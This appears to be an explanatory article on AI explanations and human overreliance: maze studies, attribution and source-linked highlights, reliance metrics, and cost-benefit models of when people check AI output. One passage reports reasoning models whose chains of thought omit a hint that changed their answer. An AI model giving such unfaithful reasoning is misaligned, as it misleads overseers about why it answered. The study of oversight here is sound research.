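# Highlighted and written AI explanations: how the effort of checking affects reliance

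## What highlighted and written explanations are, and how reliance is measured

Many AI systems give an answer but leave the decision to a person. For example, a radiologist may read an X-ray next to a program's diagnosis, or a fact-checker may read a claim next to a language model's verdict. The AI's answer, or prediction, is sometimes wrong, so designers often add an explanation of why the system gave it. A highlight explanation marks parts of the problem itself, such as words in a text or a region of an image. A written explanation gives the reasons in words. Researchers disagree about whether either form helps people catch wrong predictions, and much of the disagreement is about how much time and mental effort a user needs to check a prediction.

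*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) used mazes to compare highlighted and written explanations. Participants saw a maze with four possible exits, only one of them correct, and an AI's suggestion of which exit to take. Some saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, while others got the same route as written directions ("left, up, right, up" and so on). Whenever the suggested exit was wrong, the route went through a wall. Someone looking at the drawn route can find the wall by following the line. Someone reading the directions has to trace the route from the start, one step at a time, until a step hits a wall. On a 25-by-25 grid, one of the sizes in the study, anyone who loses their place has to begin again. That extra effort changed how often people accepted wrong exits, although both explanations contained the same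 information.

### Kinds of highlight and kinds of written explanation

The drawn route is a path highlight. It shows the whole way to the answer, so if the answer is wrong, there is a visible fault somewhere along the route. Path highlights are rare in research. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) tabulated 29 tests of explanations in AI-assisted decisions. One used path highlights, while 18 used scores for how much each part of the input mattered to the model.

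Those scores give rise to the attribution highlight, which marks the input parts that most influenced the model. There are two common ways to compute them. One is to delete or mask a part of the input and measure how the output changes. If f(x) is the model's score for its prediction on input x, the attribution of part i is

a_i = f(x) − f(x without part i).

Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive. Removing the word "wowed" lowers the probability to 0.70, so "wowed" gets a score of 0.20. Removing "the" leaves it at 0.90, so "the" gets zero. The interface then colours the words with the highest scores. For images, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) moved a grey square over a photograph and recorded where the probability of the correct class dropped.

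The other way uses gradients. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman took the derivative of the class score with respect to the image. A large value at a pixel means a tiny change there would move the score a lot. Maps made from raw gradients tend to be speckled, and *SmoothGrad* (2017) describes their match with the regions a person would pick out as "rough at best".

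Both calculations depend on choices that the user never sees. With masking, for instance, somebody has to decide what replaces the missing part, such as a blank, an average value or a sample from other data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys such methods and concludes that none is free of assumptions. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, so two programs can colour the same review quite differently. A more basic limit is that the formula above does not include the right answer. The subtraction gives a tidy set of coloured words whether the prediction is right or wrong, so an attribution highlight may not show that the prediction is wrong.

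A source-linked highlight ties a phrase in the AI's response to the passage or fact it draws on. In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), a language model first repeats the user's question with tags around the key facts, then writes its answer with matching tags around the phrases that use those facts. The interface shows each matching pair in the same colour. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) links spans of generated text about structured data to fields in a table. A reader who doubts a figure can go straight to the cell it came from, but the highlight does not show whether the reasoning that uses the figure is sound.

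Written explanations also vary in form. The maze directions are a list of short steps, and a patient user can test every one. A free-text argument is a sentence or paragraph of reasons with a looser structure. Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that it may include information that is not in the input, which the user then has to check. A chain of thought is the series of reasoning steps that a language model generates before its final answer. Engineers introduced it mainly to make answers more accurate, and it came to be used as an explanation as well. Some systems instead generate the answer first and then a text conditioned on it, so the reasons in the text cannot have led to the answer. Highlights and written explanations can also be combined. For example, Nguyen and colleagues' method produces a chain of thought with source-linked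 highlights.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

People call an explanation "good" for at least four reasons. It may be faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects the process that produced the prediction. It may be factually correct, meaning that what it says about the world is true. It may be plausible, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines as convincing to humans. Or it may be useful for checking, meaning that a user can work out from it whether the prediction is right. An explanation can have any one of these qualities and lack another, and people arguing about whether "explanations work" often switch between these meanings.

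Chains of thought provide the clearest cases of explanations that are plausible but not faithful. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, which was sometimes an answer that the user seemed to favour. When the hint changed a model's answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. In the remaining cases, the reader gets an argument for the answer that doesn't mention the hint. Part of the cause may be how developers build and test these systems. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that research on language models overemphasises explanations that sound right.

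An explanation can also be faithful without being useful. Fok and Weld give the example of a large linear model that displays all its numerical weights. The weights show exactly how the model reached its output, but no user could check an answer with them. They also describe a film review that opens with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. The AI labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlighted words are in the review and may be what led the model to its label, but a reader who looks only at them sees good support for a wrong answer. The same style of highlighting works well for a question such as where Albert Einstein was born, if the user trusts the source, because the highlighted words "born in Ulm" are enough to confirm the answer.

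An explanation can even help users catch a wrong prediction because the explanation is factually false. When the AI in the maze study suggested a wrong exit, the route it showed was blocked by a wall, which revealed the error. Error visibility is how readily an explanation shows the user that a wrong prediction is wrong. Faithfulness had little to do with this effect, because the researchers simulated the AI by generating the suggestions and routes themselves. There was no model whose reasoning the routes could reflect.

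Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose heat map marks random content words when the prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this map than without it, because they would trust the sensible-looking maps and distrust the silly ones. They would do this without examining the answer, and they would learn nothing about how the model works. Better decisions by users in an experiment are therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

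### Counting what people accept and reject

A person who receives a prediction can accept it or reject it, and the prediction is right or wrong, which makes four outcomes. Take 100 predictions of which 80 are right, the same accuracy that Vasconcelos and colleagues gave their maze AI in most conditions, and an invented user who responds like this:

| | 80 right predictions | 20 wrong predictions |
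|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 76 (appropriate reliance) | 12 (overreliance) |
| User rejects | 4 (underreliance) | 8 (appropriate reliance) |

Overreliance is the share of wrong predictions that the user accepts, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. Underreliance is the share of right predictions that the user rejects, here 4 out of 80, or 5%. Team accuracy also depends on how often the user finds the true exit after rejecting a wrong one, since three other exits remain. If the user finds it in 6 of the 8 cases, the team gets 76 + 6 = 82 answers right, compared with the AI's 80. Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together do better than either alone, so it also depends on the person's own score. People in the pilot studies for the mazes averaged 83.5% without help, slightly more than the team's 82%.

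A user who accepts all 100 predictions, 80 right and 20 wrong, has 80% accuracy, zero underreliance and 100% overreliance. A second user accepts 70 of the right predictions and 10 of the wrong ones, and finds the correct answer in the 10 wrong cases they reject. This user's accuracy is also 80%, because the 10 errors they corrected offset the 10 right predictions they rejected, but their overreliance is only 50%. Reporting accuracy alone would hide this difference.

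The overall rate of agreement with the AI is no better a guide. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that team accuracy can vary widely at the same rate of acceptance. In the example here, a user who accepts 80 of the 100 predictions could reach 100% accuracy by accepting all the right ones and correcting the rest, or fall to 60% by rejecting 20 right ones and accepting every wrong one.

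A person can give the same wrong answer as the AI without having followed it. Someone who guesses at random will match a wrong suggestion 25% of the time when there are four exits to choose from, and 50% of the time on a yes-or-no question. A person may also make the same mistake as the AI independently. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) make this objection to measuring overreliance by counting agreement in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*.

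Many researchers therefore ask for the person's own answer first, then show the prediction and allow a change. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter definition, counting overreliance only when the person was right at first, the AI was wrong, and the person switched. Suppose the user in the table had answered first, been right on 10 of the 20 mazes where the AI was wrong, and then switched to the AI's answer on 4 of those 10. Overreliance would be 4 out of 10, or 40%, by the stricter count, compared with 60% for the same behaviour by the simpler count. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that roughly ten used each approach.

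Percentages from different experiments may not be comparable. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports overreliance of just 1.7% among teams answering questions with AI help, but this is a percentage of the occasions when the humans were initially correct. It can't be directly compared with a figure of 60% of all wrong predictions. Asking for a first answer also changes the situation, since those users have already worked on the problem, unlike users who see the AI's answer straight away. Below, overreliance means the share of wrong predictions that users accept, unless a study defined it differently.

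All these counts treat a prediction as something a user accepts or rejects whole. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that this holds for language models, whose responses are often partly right, so a user may keep one sentence and discard the next. Fok and Weld object that a person who is right 60% of the time should accept the answers of an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, yet accepting one of its rare errors counts as overreliance. They would rather judge reliance by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person, given what the person knew. A high rate of overreliance therefore shows that users accepted wrong answers, but it takes further evidence to show that they were careless.

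In many early experiments, people who saw explanations accepted wrong predictions about as often as people who saw only the prediction, and sometimes more often. Researchers had expected explanations to reduce this error because they thought a person who saw a faulty reason would look harder at the answer.

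## The view that people check when checking is worth the effort

Looking harder at an answer takes time and effort, though, and a person may have good reason not to do it. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance comes from this choice. Someone who receives a prediction can do the task alone, check the AI's answer, or simply accept it. The first two take work, while accepting takes almost none. People weigh the effort and benefit of each option, roughly and largely unconsciously, and choose the one that seems best. If they choose to accept the AI's answers, they accept the wrong ones along with the right ones.

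Vasconcelos and colleagues argue against the view that explanations can't reduce overreliance because people inherently avoid effortful thinking or settle on the first answer they see. They point to how often people overrule software. People rarely send a suggested auto-reply to an important email from their boss, for example, and they correct a virtual assistant that has misunderstood them. A bad reply to the boss can have serious consequences, and a misunderstood request is easy to notice because the speaker knows what they asked for.

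Many chatbot users also say they check answers. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, and about 75% of those who answered a question on checking said they did it at least sometimes. These habits are self-reported, and the figure doesn't show whether people check the answers that are wrong. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that a chatbot user can quickly compare an answer with another source, whereas in many decision-support settings an independent check is impossible when the decision is made.

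### Roots in research on mental effort

Psychologists described this trade-off long before AI assistants existed. *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1993) shows how people balance effort against accuracy when they choose how to decide. Someone looking for a flat could score every listing on rent, size and commute, or take the first one below a certain rent. Scoring every listing usually leads to a better flat, but it may take all weekend.

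Todd and Benbasat (1991), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Computer Based Decision Aids*, applied the idea to software. In three experiments, people chose among options using programs that took over different parts of the work, such as processing information or remembering it. People adapted their strategies to their program in ways that saved effort. Todd and Benbasat (1992), in *The Use of Information in Decision-Making*, recorded people thinking aloud and found that those with a decision aid used no more information than those without one, so they did not put the saved effort into a deeper analysis.

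There is also evidence that people treat thinking itself as a burden. Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, ran six experiments on whether the "law of less work", which researchers had tested mostly on physical effort, also holds for mental effort. Participants chose freely between courses of action that made different mental demands. Kool and Botvinick (2014) drew on this and similar research to argue that people weigh what they gain from mental work against the effort it takes, and only make that effort reliably when they have something to gain. Da Silva Castanheira and Otto (2026), in *Demand avoidance in value-based choice under risk*, say this is still the dominant view, although researchers have tested it less on choices about what an option is worth.

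Vasconcelos and colleagues adapted their main principle from Todd and Benbasat's work. If a tool makes a strategy cheaper or more rewarding than the alternatives, more people will use that strategy. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when it makes checking cheaper, and do little when it doesn't. They drew five predictions from this:

1. The harder the task, the more an explanation reduces overreliance compared with a prediction alone, because it saves more work.
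2. The less effort an explanation takes to understand, the lower overreliance is.
3. The more money a right answer earns, the lower overreliance is.
4. The harder the task, the more value people place on an explanation.
5. The less effort an explanation takes to understand, the more value people place on the AI that gives it.

### The choice as an inequality

Vasconcelos and colleagues state their framework in words. An inequality can express the core of it, though the formula below is not theirs and it leaves out the option of doing the task alone. Let V be what a right answer is worth to the user, a the accuracy that the user believes the AI has, q the accuracy the user would reach after checking, and c the cost of checking. Accepting the prediction is worth V × a on average. Checking it is worth V × q, minus c. So it pays to check when

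V(q − a) > c.

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time (a = 0.80) and a user who checks is right 98% of the time (q = 0.98). The maze study paid bonuses of 50 cents and 1 cent for a right answer. The average gain from checking is 50 × (0.98 − 0.80) = 9 cents with the larger bonus and 0.18 cents with the smaller one.

Whether 9 cents is enough depends on the explanation. The maze participants earned $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. Suppose they value their effort at that rate, and that it takes 6 seconds to follow a highlighted path and 36 seconds to match a written path to the maze (both times are invented). Checking the highlight costs 2 cents of effort, and checking the written path costs 12. With the 50-cent bonus, a user should check the highlight but accept the written path unchecked. With the 1-cent bonus, neither check is worth the effort, so the same person could look careful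 or careless depending on the format and the bonus.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, published a very similar inequality for the choice between accepting the AI's answer and solving the task alone. In their model, a person accepts when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β),

where P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right, λ is the effort of solving the task, γ is the reward for a right answer and β the penalty for a wrong one. Say the person would be right 90% of the time and the AI 80%, the effort is worth 1 penny, and reward and penalty add up to 6 pence. The threshold is 0.90 − 1/6, or about 0.73, so the person accepts the AI's answer despite being the better judge. This person knows every number exactly and still overrelies, which is why Holstein and colleagues blame the incentives.

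In a test of this view, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs with an AI's help. The baseline group earned 6 pence for each right answer and accepted the AI's label without trying the problem 50.5% of the time. A second group earned 3 pence for a right answer and another 3 for reaching it independently, and they accepted the AI's label without trying 13.0% of the time. The rate was 19.9% in a third group, who could earn a 6-pence bonus for independent work, but only on photographs where the AI had low confidence.

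People clearly responded to the payoffs, but it is less clear that they examined the AI's answers more closely. The bonus paid them for declining the AI's help, which is easier than catching its errors. Team accuracy hardly changed; it was 64.3% in the baseline group, 63.2% with the flat bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. Both bonuses also led to underreliance, as people accepted the AI less on photographs where it did better than humans. Some people chose to "solve" a photograph and then submitted the AI's own label, at a rate of 45.4% in the flat-bonus group and 17.3% in the baseline group.

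### Why a more accurate AI needs a cheaper check

In the inequality, the gain from checking shrinks as a rises, because there are fewer errors to find. Suppose the AI in the example improves to 99% accuracy and a check still fixes nine out of ten AI errors, which raises q to 0.999. This assumption is fairer than keeping the user's accuracy after checking at 98%, which would mean that checking made the result worse. The gain at a 50-cent bonus is then 50 × 0.009 = 0.45 cents, a twentieth of the earlier figure. The table uses the same assumptions for other levels of accuracy and converts the gain into time at 20 cents a minute.

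| AI accuracy | Accuracy after checking | Gain from checking (50-cent bonus) | Longest check worth making |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% | 9 cents | 27 seconds |
| 90% | 99% | 4.5 cents | 13.5 seconds |
| 95% | 99.5% | 2.25 cents | about 7 seconds |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.45 cents | about 1.4 seconds |

The highlight, which takes six seconds to check, stops being worth checking a little above 95%. At 99%, a right answer would have to be worth more than $2.22 to justify checking the highlight, and more than $13.33 to justify checking the written path.

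A more accurate AI can make the final answers worse. Suppose the user values the effort of checking at 9 cents, with the same 50-cent bonus. If the AI is 75% accurate, checking adds an average of 11.25 cents in bonuses, so the user checks and ends up right 97.5% of the time. If the AI is 85% accurate, checking adds only 6.75 cents, so the user accepts everything and is right 85% of the time. The user is still better off with the more accurate AI, because the saved effort is worth more to them than the lost bonuses, but anyone who depends on the answers is worse off.

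Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found a similar pattern among recruiters. As Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute describes the experiment, he told recruiters roughly how good their AI was before they began. Those whose AI was about 75% accurate spent more time on each application, checked its claims and outperformed those whose AI was about 85% accurate. His paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, gives a formal model in which higher AI accuracy weakens the incentive to make an effort.

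The problem is worse when an employer bears most of the loss from a mistake. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. As in the inequality above, the benefit of checking is proportional to the AI's error rate. The paper shows that a more capable AI can lead workers who are poor at checking to hand over so much that their employer gets worse work than it did before they had AI. This happens even if the workers are perfectly rational, and it happens more if they overestimate the AI. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon conclude that the more reliable the AI, the more an employer has to pay to keep reviewers vigilant (summarised in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*). The table may even be too optimistic, since it assumes that people go on catching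 nine errors in ten, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a decision about how many minutes to spend. In his example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to repair, while a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. Checking is then worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. The best checking time is about 12 minutes at an error rate of 10% and about 4 minutes at 2%. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts are wrong and get through, because the reviewer checks for less time as the AI improves. A better AI therefore saves time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until it is good enough to go unchecked. Halving the time it takes to find an error would halve the rate at which errors get through. The exact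 numbers depend on an assumed curve for how quickly people find errors, and Lijo reports that the rate doesn't stay constant under other curves.

Outside the laboratory, a check can take far longer than a few seconds. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, included the time experts needed to review the AI's work. Lijo calculates from its figures that review time alone limited the speed-up from GPT-5 to 3.6 times.

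### Rereading earlier experiments

The framework could also explain why explanations made no difference in many early experiments. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that researchers had mostly tested explanations that took about as much work as the task itself. Bansal and colleagues, for example, gave people arguments for answers to comprehension questions, and reading such an argument takes about as much effort as reading the passage. Buçinca and colleagues showed people an AI's calorie estimates for each ingredient of a meal, and adding these up is about as hard as guessing the total. Such explanations leave c in the inequality unchanged, so someone who would not have checked the bare prediction has no new reason to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues contrast this with open-domain question answering, where finding the answer without help takes more work and where another team found that some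 explanations helped people detect errors.

Cognitive forcing makes users think before they can follow the AI, for instance by asking for their own answer first. In their framework, Vasconcelos and colleagues treat this as extra effort required to accept the AI's answer. If that effort is k, checking is worthwhile when V(q − a) > c − k. In the maze example, checking the written path takes 12 cents' worth of effort and gains 9 cents, so a rule that adds more than 3 cents' worth of effort to accepting would make checking worthwhile. The rule must add this effort to accepting but not to checking. A delay that everyone sits through, including those who check, doesn't change the comparison unless people use the wait to examine the answer. The rule also applies when the AI is right, and Buçinca and colleagues' forcing rules made people reject more right predictions as well as more wrong ones.

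### What users would have to know

The framework predicts that, across many people, overreliance will fall when checking takes less effort or right answers earn more. It doesn't require anyone to calculate V(q − a), and nobody in the maze study did. But people need some idea of these quantities for their choices to make sense, and each one is hard to judge.

An AI's accuracy is hard to learn from experience. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not tell participants how accurate the AI was. Participants with the easy and medium mazes could judge it only from ten practice mazes with feedback, in which the AI made two errors. That record is statistically compatible with a true accuracy from about 44% to 97%. The professional reviewer in Lijo's example would have to check 352 drafts without finding an error to be 95% confident that the error rate was low enough to stop checking.

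People also learn less about the AI once they stop checking it. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) assumes this in a simulation where users solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. Those who verify learn how good the answer was, while those who accept get a noisier and more favorable impression. Some survey evidence links experience of errors to checking. In *Alignment Debt* (2025), 91.5% of users who had trouble with unreliable output said they checked it against other sources, compared with 80.8% of other users. But people who check more will also find more errors, so the survey can't show which came first.

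Users find it even harder to judge how accurate they would be if they checked, because they have to estimate this before checking. Faster checking doesn't always improve accuracy, although Cachon, quoted in Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, says that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve outcomes. When *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for reviewing an AI agent's work, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. They therefore could not rely on their added confidence as a sign that their checks had become more accurate.

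### Whether the framework can be wrong

A more serious objection is that the framework could explain any result if researchers decide how much effort checking took only after seeing whether people checked. Some reinterpretations of earlier experiments have this weakness. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations failed in one of Bansal and colleagues' tasks because the task was too easy, and in another because the explanations were too complicated. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither is based on a measurement of effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues also explain cognitive forcing in two ways, once as adding effort to accepting the AI's answer and once as making the task harder. They had predicted that highlights would reduce overreliance on their own medium-sized mazes. When this didn't happen, they suggested that those mazes may not have been hard enough.

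The value of a right answer, V, is also easy to adjust. In most of the maze experiments, participants received a flat fee with no bonus. If only money mattered, V would be zero and nobody would check, yet highlights still reduced overreliance on the hardest mazes. Participants must have cared about being right for other reasons, such as enjoyment, which some of them mentioned. That is plausible, but a researcher who can choose V after seeing the results can make the view fit almost any behaviour.

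Huang and colleagues give an example of inferring the effort of checking in this way. They used records of one clinician reading 38 chest X-ray cases, and counted a case as right only if all 14 diagnoses matched the experts' labels. The clinician got 44.7% of cases right alone and 39.5% with the AI, and took about a third less time with it. The AI by itself got 36.8% right. By fitting their model to these numbers, they inferred that the clinician caught only 9.3% of the AI's errors while spending over 90% of the assisted time on checking. The clinician may really have checked that inefficiently, or may have spent the time on something else, such as reading the X-ray afresh. The records don't show which, and Huang and colleagues present this as an illustration, not a test of the model.

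Researchers can avoid this problem by setting or measuring the effort and reward of checking before they look at reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues did part of this by varying maze size, explanation format and pay, and by preregistering most of their hypotheses. They also measured the value of explanations separately from reliance, with a method from research on mental effort. Participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's prediction for 100 credits and solving one with an explanation as well for 50. If they took the explanation, the next offer for it fell to 25 credits, and if they refused, it rose to 75. After five choices, the credits they were willing to give up showed how much they valued the effort that the explanation saved. It would count against the framework if people gave up more credits for one kind of explanation but accepted just as many wrong answers with it.

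This view would also be in doubt if people accepted more wrong answers with an explanation than with a bare prediction. People can ignore an explanation that is hard to check, so it shouldn't make them check less. The inequality could fit this result only if the explanation raised a, the user's belief about how often the AI is right. The result would then come from the AI seeming more reliable rather than from a change in the effort of checking.

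## The view that explanations persuade

In several experiments, people accepted more wrong answers from an AI when an explanation came with them. One interpretation is that people seldom inspect the reasons and treat an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. Similarly, a car owner may trust the total on a bill more when the mechanic talks through every line, even without checking any of the items.

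In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) base this view on dual-process theory, which holds that people make most decisions by fast habit and rarely by slow analysis. They argue that people form a general rule about when to follow the AI instead of evaluating each explanation, and that an explanation can raise trust just by being there. Anchoring may add to this effect, because people's judgements tend to stay close to the first answer they see. For example, someone who sees the label "positive" before reading a review may read it looking for praise.

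If people react in these ways, making an explanation easier to check may not lead them to check more. In the earlier maze example with the 50-cent bonus, checking the written path gained 9 cents and cost 12. Suppose a new format cuts that cost to 5 cents but also makes the AI look more competent, so the user thinks it is right 90% of the time instead of 80%. The gain from checking falls to 50 × (0.98 − 0.90) = 4 cents, which is less than the 5-cent cost, so the user still accepts the answer unchecked.

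### More acceptance, whether or not the AI is right

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. In two of them, participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were mostly positive or negative. In the third, they answered 20 multiple-choice logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, with 84% right on the reviews and 65% on the LSAT questions. Copying the AI therefore gained participants little, unlike in many earlier experiments, where the AI was far more accurate than they were. On the reviews, participants also earned extra for beating the AI's score.

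About 100 people worked in each condition. Some had no AI, some saw its prediction with a confidence percentage, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanations were highlights. Most were attribution highlights computed from the model, but one condition used phrases a researcher picked by hand. For the LSAT questions, they were written arguments of at most two sentences. A researcher condensed the arguments for right answers from a test-preparation book and made up equally confident ones for wrong answers. Some participants saw reasons only for the AI's answer, and some saw reasons for its top two answers. A third design added reasons for the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low.

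No explanation improved accuracy significantly more than showing the AI's prediction and confidence percentage. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% with the prediction and its confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights for the AI's answer. But on both the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, seeing reasons for only the AI's answer had opposite effects that don't show up in the averages. It made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This happened with both highlights and written arguments.

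The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, showing highlights for its answer improved accuracy by 5% compared with showing only its confidence percentage. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people who saw the AI make obvious mistakes came to rely on it less.

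A defender of the cost-benefit view can reply that neither format made checking easy, which fits participants' own accounts. Among participants who mentioned using the explanations, 17% of those judging reviews but only 2% of those answering LSAT questions said they had used them to check the AI. The difficulty of checking explains why the explanations didn't help, but not why they made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. Participants could have ignored the highlights and read the review, which took about 17 seconds.

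Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern with newer AI. They gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, and responses from a fictional assistant that was right half the time. Adding a written explanation to a bare answer raised agreement from 67.2% to 78.2% when the answer was right, and from 78.2% to 82.8% when it was wrong. Agreement with bare wrong answers was high partly because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong on their own. Participants rated how well the explanations justified the answers, giving an average of 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

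Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, one response claimed that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave Brazil 213 million people out of about 430 million. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. The difference suggests that some people read the explanations and checked them. Still, participants accepted most of the answers with contradictory explanations, even though a few seconds' thought would have exposed the problem. On the cost-benefit view, this is because they had little to gain from checking, since Kim and colleagues paid everyone a flat $3.75.

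People may also judge reasons by whether they like the conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read chains of thought with planted errors. Those who agreed more with the model's verdict trusted it more and found fewer of the errors. This is a correlation, so missing an error may have led people to agree.

If an explanation works mainly by being present, its format should matter little. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared visual, rule-based and verbal explanations in an experiment with 213 people. Explanations raised trust, and the three formats did not differ significantly. However, the experiment measured trust with a questionnaire, and people can report the same trust in two systems while catching more errors with one of them.

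### Making people think first

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether cognitive forcing could interrupt people's habit of following the AI. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses make professionals reconsider a first impression. Participants saw a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers to both parts and was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, and the carbohydrate savings and flavour match of each suggested replacement.

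The researchers compared three forcing designs with two ordinary ones that showed the suggestion and explanation at once. In the forcing designs, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. The analysis covered 199 people, who each used two designs. Forcing reduced overreliance on the AI in choosing an ingredient from 64% to 48%. When the AI was wrong, people picked the right ingredient 27% of the time with forcing and 8% without it. People who had no AI got the same questions right 49% of the time, so wrong suggestions substantially reduced accuracy even with forcing.

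Anchoring on the first answer can't be the whole explanation. People who gave their own answer first had no suggestion to anchor on, yet the three forcing designs did not differ significantly. Some participants presumably gave up a correct answer, which fits better with the idea that they saw the AI as more competent than themselves.

Forcing also made people less accurate when the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues don't report this directly, but it follows roughly from their averages. Across all questions, people picked the right ingredient 56% of the time with the ordinary designs and 57% with forcing. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, accuracy on the other three quarters must have fallen from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled out most of the gain on the questions the AI got wrong.

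People also tended to do best on the AI's wrong suggestions with the designs they trusted and liked least, although the average differences in trust and preference were not significant. They rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. A company that chose its interface by user ratings could therefore let more errors through.

On the cost-benefit view, forcing works because it makes accepting the answer more laborious. The experiment can't rule this out, and it can't show that explanations increased overreliance either, because no group saw the AI's suggestion without an explanation. Following the AI was also sensible, since someone who copied every suggestion would have picked the right ingredient 75% of the time, compared with 42% for people without an AI. The AI's errors fit the cost-benefit view less well. When the AI was wrong, its list left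 out the main source of carbohydrates. Anyone who compared the short list with the photograph could have noticed the omission, although they would still have needed to know that the missing food was high in carbohydrates.

Later evidence on forcing is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

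*First Impressions* (2026) provides newer evidence for anchoring itself. It varied whether people read an AI summary before or after customers' reviews of a product. The summary influenced their attitudes and purchase intentions more when it came first, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. This is not evidence of overreliance, though, because there is no right answer to whether someone should like a product.

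Time pressure provides another test of the cost-benefit view, because each minute of checking uses up more of the time available. If the view is right, people in a hurry should accept wrong advice more often. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found no such increase in a pathology task, although time pressure did move people's answers closer to the AI's wrong ones. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, occurred in only about 7% of cases, which may be too few to reveal an effect.

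### Arguments that are convincingly wrong

A person can also read an explanation carefully and still be convinced by a bad argument. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, studied this with 80 crowdworkers, who each judged whether 20 claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check. The workers were split evenly into five groups. The first saw only the claim, and the second also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, as if from a search engine. The third saw the claim and a short paragraph in which ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, gave a verdict and its reasons. The fourth saw two ChatGPT paragraphs, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The fifth saw both the passages and the single explanation.

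People took 1.01 minutes per claim with the explanations and 2.53 minutes with the passages, and were about as accurate with either, at 74% and 73%. With the claim alone, they were right 59% of the time. The results differ depending on whether ChatGPT's verdict was right.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
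| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments on both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

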